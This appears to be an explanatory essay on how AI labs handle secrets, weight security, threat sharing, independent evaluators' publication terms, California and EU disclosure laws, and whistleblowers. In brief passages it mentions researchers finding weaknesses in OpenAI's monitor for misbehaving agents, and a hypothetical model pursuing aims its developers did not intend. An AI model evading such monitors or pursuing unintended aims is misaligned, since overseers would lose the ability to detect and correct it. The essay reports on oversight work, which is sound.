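Each person who knows a secret adds to the chance that it gets out. Wasil and colleagues illustrate this with employees who each have a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret. If n people know it and act independently, the formula for the unilateralist's curse gives the chance of at least one leak:

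1 − 0.995^n

If a lab tells 100 people, the chance of a leak is 39%. The review mistakenly gives 60%, which is the chance that nobody leaks. Its figure for 500 people, 92%, is correct. For 20 people, the chance of a leak is just under 10%.

Employees do not leak independently of one another. One fraudulent email may fool several of them, or a quarrel with management may prompt a whole team to talk. If leaks cluster like this, the chance that a secret gets out is lower than the formula suggests, because the leakers are concentrated in fewer incidents.

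Employees also differ in how likely they are to leak. If 98 of the 100 were certain to stay silent and the other two each had a 25% chance of leaking, the average chance of staying silent would still be 99.5%, but the chance of a leak would rise to 44%. A lab should therefore consider whom it tells as well as how many people it tells. Wasil and colleagues also don't say how long the employees have to stay silent. If each employee has a 99.5% chance of staying silent for one year, the chance of a leak among 100 people within three years is 78%.

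The formula counts only people, but a lab's AI agents may also be able to read its internal files. METR's *Updates*, a list of work by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes a test of OpenAI's system for catching misbehaviour by its own agents. In three weeks, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in the system.

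Outsiders may also break in and steal a model's weights. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND described 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery and tampering with hardware. It also set out five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND advised labs to keep weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access and prepare for disloyal staff. It expected protection against the most capable states to need much more investment over several years.

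These measures suit weights better than ideas, because a security team can notice someone copying hundreds of gigabytes, but an employee can explain the main idea behind a training method in a sentence. The benefit of withholding either one depends on the lab's security. If a foreign intelligence service can read the lab's files, withholding findings keeps them from universities and honest competitors but not from the people the lab worried about most.

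### Warning other labs

Labs should share some findings with outsiders they trust but not with the public. In an example from Wasil and colleagues, a lab discovers that in certain situations its model has dangerous abilities or pursues aims its developers did not intend. Publishing the details could help someone misuse the model, but other labs may be training models with the same fault. The review suggests that labs share such findings within a trusted group, whose members could then slow down or work on a solution together.

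The idea comes from American centres, first set up in 1998, where companies in the same industry exchange threat reports and have experts analyse them. Wasil and colleagues leave it to later research to work out who should belong to an AI version, what members should share and how competitors could share it legally.

The Frontier Model Forum now does part of this. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share three kinds of information:

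- weaknesses in models or their safeguards that someone could exploit
- attempts to attack or manipulate models
- abilities that could threaten public safety or national security

Labs can share the first two kinds of finding fairly easily. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so a warning is useful to other labs, and it reveals little about how to build a better product. Findings about dangerous abilities are harder to share, because a lab that tells its rivals what its new model can do also shows them what to aim for, as happened with GPT-3. The lab could reduce this problem by sharing the test but not its own score, so that other members could check whether their models had the same ability.

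The forum includes none of the Chinese companies that build most of the leading open-weight models, so warnings shared only among its members don't reach the developers whose mistakes would be hardest to reverse. The exchange is also confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge how much the members tell each other.

An evaluator can sometimes see information that labs would not share with one another. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the danger from AI agents that companies use internally, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

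### What evaluators may publish

A lab can show an evaluator things it would not show the public. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious people and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators access to this material and has them report their evidence and conclusions. Because the public then depends on the evaluators, it matters what they are free to say.

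METR used that freedom in May 2026 when it reviewed a report by Anthropic. The report argued that neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor any of Anthropic's less capable models was at all likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey about the use of its model and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but other tests since the model's release had shown the model's limits. If Anthropic had controlled the text, it could have published METR's agreement without the criticism.

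That autumn, labs began inviting evaluators into their offices, where the evaluators would see far more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

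According to two unnamed people, the labs feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having lab employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Another person told Reuters that trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments over what to remove.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) gives the companies' answers. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but it kept a right to approve new firms' reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. The strict demands may have been an early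 bargaining position, since one source thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8.

A week later, Anthropic announced that it would give METR's staff access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

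In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

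Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but a company protecting its lead could give the same one. Readers cannot check most of the evidence, so those who don't trust Anthropic have to trust METR. METR acknowledged that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations.

On November 16, OpenAI announced its own arrangements, a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised. Transluce also stated, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but thought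 OpenAI appeared to be retreating from Altman's promise. He also noted that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

The table compares the terms for three of the evaluators.

| Evaluator | What the lab can have removed | What the evaluator can say about the cuts | Delay or veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made cuts, and whether findings depended on the missing material | No veto |
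| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | How the cuts affect its conclusions | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Trade secrets and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | OpenAI can request a delay, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

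The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious of these limits, because outsiders have few other ways to learn about such models. OpenAI partly makes up for it by letting Transluce give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on findings the public never sees, but it belongs to the organisation under assessment. If a government testing centre also received the complete findings, somebody without a stake in the company could judge whether the omissions from the public version were fair.

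According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo Research cannot publish information from a conversation with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents an employee's mistake from being published as a finding. It also gives OpenAI influence over whether its employees' statements are published, although Apollo can report that the company declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

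Labs have reason to be cautious, since every evaluator is another place where secrets can leak. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Money can also limit what evaluators say. A firm that hopes for years of work from a lab has a reason to soften its criticism, even if its contract lets it publish everything. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the same piece that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators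 should see or how they should report it.

### What labs must tell the public

The dispute over Google's late safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro was partly about when a model counts as released. Google had called the first version experimental. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its promise to report on its models. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and to name the outside organizations that tested each model.

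Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. Even if both claims are true, they do not answer the complaint, because people using the model in its first weeks could not read the results of those checks.

California and the European Union now have laws on this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act's safety duties cover the most powerful models, normally those that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. Companies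 can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | The developer's safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its catastrophic-risk assessments | A summary of the training data, plus summaries of safety documents where the code considers them necessary |
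| What officials get | Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Technical documentation on request, reports of serious incidents and, under the code, a full safety report on each model |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law would have required Google to publish its report by launch day. But the law does not count sharing a model as deployment if the main purpose is to have others help develop or evaluate it. A company might try to describe a public preview that way, though this would be hard to defend if millions of ordinary customers could use it.

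Neither law forces a lab to publish its training methods. The lab in the earlier example could keep its cheaper method secret, but in California it would still have to publish a summary of the catastrophic risks it had assessed in a model trained that way. California also lets developers remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety from what they publish. They must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. METR has a similar right to report Anthropic's cuts, but under California's law the company writes the explanation.

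The EU relies more on officials, who receive much more detail than the public. California's officials also learn some things the public does not, including a developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. These officials may therefore learn about models that Transluce cannot discuss, but only what the developer has noticed and chosen to put in its summary. A $1 million fine is unlikely to deter a company that spends billions on computing power.

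### Employees who want to say more

Employees sometimes think their company tells outsiders too little. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

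Korbak said he had heard that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

When a lab dismisses researchers for sharing information, outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissal was fair without knowing what the researchers shared. A company can reasonably dismiss someone who gives away trade secrets, but an evaluator will learn little from employees who are afraid to answer questions. If the lab and the evaluator agreed in writing on what staff may discuss, it would be easier to show whether an employee had broken the rules or the company had treated her unfairly.

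California's law might not have protected the three. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to private evaluators or journalists.

Wilkins reported that Google DeepMind's London employees are also frustrated by legal limits on what they may say. British law already overrides any agreement that would stop a worker from making certain disclosures in the public interest, such as those about a danger to health or safety. However, it sets stricter conditions for going to the press than for telling an employer or a regulator. An employee who believes that her company exaggerates how well it understands its models might struggle to show that the exaggeration puts anyone in danger.

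In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also wanted staff to be able to go public without retaliation if those routes failed, as long as they avoided releasing trade secrets unnecessarily.

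Wasil and colleagues had suggested anonymous reporting a year earlier, for anything from a colleague's risky behaviour to signs that a model might be sentient. They cited a centre that collects UFO sightings as an example of how to make strange reports feel normal. They thought an industry-wide system might help employees whose company was not taking a risk seriously.

California now requires large developers to give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, and to send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Need-to-know rules make anonymity harder to preserve, because if only 20 people know about a dangerous finding, their managers may easily guess who reported it.
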